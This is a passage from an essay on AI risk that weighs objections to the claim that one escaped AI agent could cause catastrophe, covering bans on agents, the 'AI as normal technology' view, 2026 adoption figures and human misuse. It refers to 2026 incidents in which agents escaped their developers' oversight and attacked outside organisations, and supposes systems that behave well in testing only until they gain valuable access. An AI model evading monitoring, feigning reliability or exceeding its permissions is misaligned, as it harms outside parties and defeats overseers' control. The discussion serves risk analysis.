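People could still choose to restrict AI agents despite the commercial demand for them. Governments have banned profitable products before, such as leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. A narrower rule could require human approval only for the most capable models or the most consequential actions. An agent that asks before paying for a hotel is nearly as convenient as one that doesn't.

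The greater difficulty is that nearly everyone has to comply with a ban on dangerous agents if one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 20 developers can build such an agent and each independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all 20 comply is only 36%, and it rises only to 82% if each has a 99% chance. Users have to comply too, because a short program can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next action and carrying that action out. The company that runs a model can look for such use, but nobody can reliably prevent it with an open-weight model.

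Partial compliance still has value, because fewer agents mean fewer chances of an escape, and a Scientist AI could help defend people against the remaining agents. The forecast that people will build tools instead of agents has been inaccurate so far. It would become more plausible if leading companies began to require approval for important actions and kept their customers, or if a non-agentic system matched the best agents at research for a similar cost. A continued rise in the share of important actions that agents take without approval would count against the forecast, so that share is worth measuring.

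### AI as normal technology

Other people accept that companies will build agents but expect society to absorb them gradually. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, and prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. The fullest version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions can remain in control of AI and that its effects will unfold over decades. They don't mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

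Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Hospitals, banks and power companies have further reasons to be cautious, including regulation and the harm that mistakes can cause.

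Narayanan and Kapoor also think the word "superintelligence" confuses ability with power. They argue that humans are powerful less because of their brains than because of the tools and institutions they have built, and that AI adds to those tools. In their view, an AI would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, so a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it ran anything important. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, and want several layers of control, including monitoring, automatic circuit-breakers and limiting each program to the permissions it needs. They expect much human work to become specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.

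Kaplan and Pinker share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about superintelligence. Kaplan compares intelligence to beauty, which people judge but can't measure, and Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability. This reply works better against the claim that superintelligence is meaningless than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who can accept that AI will keep improving and still ask who will give it power.

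Their later statements narrow the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes rapid access to AI from deep use of it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its free users chose them on a typical day. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with the *AI 2027* team, lists points of agreement. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that things would not be normal if "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can, arrived and spread within the decade. "Normal technology" is therefore partly a forecast about when such AI will arrive, and it does not guarantee that any future AI will be easy to control.

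### Adoption in 2026

The evidence from 2026 depends on how adoption is measured. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Very few technologies have spread so fast. But a person who asks for a recipe once a week counts as a user, and the wider economy has so far changed much less, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

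AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption, as the rapid automation of Anthropic's research shows. They have the most capable models, staff who know how to use them and few old procedures to replace. A dangerous system could escape from one of these companies before hospitals had adopted even the previous year's version. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to weaken premise 2, the claim that oversight of at least one system will fail.

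The objection that AI will remain a tool is a better answer to premise 3. An escaped system would have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe if power stations, armies and laboratories had not connected AI to their most important equipment. The companies also tightened their monitoring after the incidents of 2026, which is how people normally make a technology safer. But a capable system might break into equipment that nobody had meant to connect to it. Testing the system in minor jobs would also mislead people if it behaved well only until it had access to something worth taking.

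The rule about minimal permissions is especially hard to follow with consumer agents. An agent that can read its owner's email can often reset the passwords to other accounts, and people tend to grant access once and forget about it. The case that AI is a normal technology will become much stronger if companies can keep such permissions narrow while millions of people use agents, though the number of users alone can't settle the question. The case would also be stronger if organisations withdrew unreliable systems quickly and gave AI control over important equipment only after years of good results. It would be weaker if productivity grew very fast for several years, or if governments or companies gave AI unsupervised control of critical systems to keep up with rivals.

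### Danger from the people who use AI

Many sceptics conclude that people are the real danger. Hiltzik (2026) argues in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* that everything an AI does can be traced at some level to human activity, and that the agents in the recent incidents were still under their handlers' control. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is less worried about AI than about people who use it to oppress and kill others. Pinker cites an older version of this argument by Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the danger comes from what people make of the machine. A reader of Kaplan's essay adds that an army or a police force could use AI to spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for the result.

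These dangers are serious, and some of them don't require an escape. But they are compatible with the argument from one escape, because who is to blame for an escape is a separate question from whether anyone can control the system afterward. If a dam bursts because its engineers ignored a crack, the engineers are to blame, but they still can't stop the water. Hiltzik is right that OpenAI weakened its own safeguards, but it is harder to accept that the agents remained under control during days when the company didn't know what they were doing.

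A malicious person can also cause one system to escape, a case that Krueger and Bengio both include. If only one user in a hundred million wanted an AI to kill as many people as possible, a billion users would include about ten such people. They would need a model capable of helping and a way around its safeguards, but afterwards they might be no more able to stop the system than anyone else. In an interview with Rutt, Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would be disastrous, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which never try to escape or make themselves more explosive.

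Franzen also argues that we need not fear AI itself, because any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Tarsney summarises as the claim that there is no intrinsic connection between intelligence and final goals. Clever people can be cruel, and better reasoning helps them achieve cruel aims. Franzen may still be right about AI that learns from human writing, since training could give it human values along with human knowledge. But those values would come from how people trained it, and greater intelligence alone would not ensure them.

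People made careless mistakes in all the main incidents of 2026, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to attack an outside organisation. The claim that only people are dangerous would be well supported if every serious incident followed from a deliberate order to do harm. Checking users' identities and restricting access would then be the most important defences. If agents keep attacking outside organisations after developers have fixed their sandboxes and turned on their monitors, it will be much harder to blame careless people alone.
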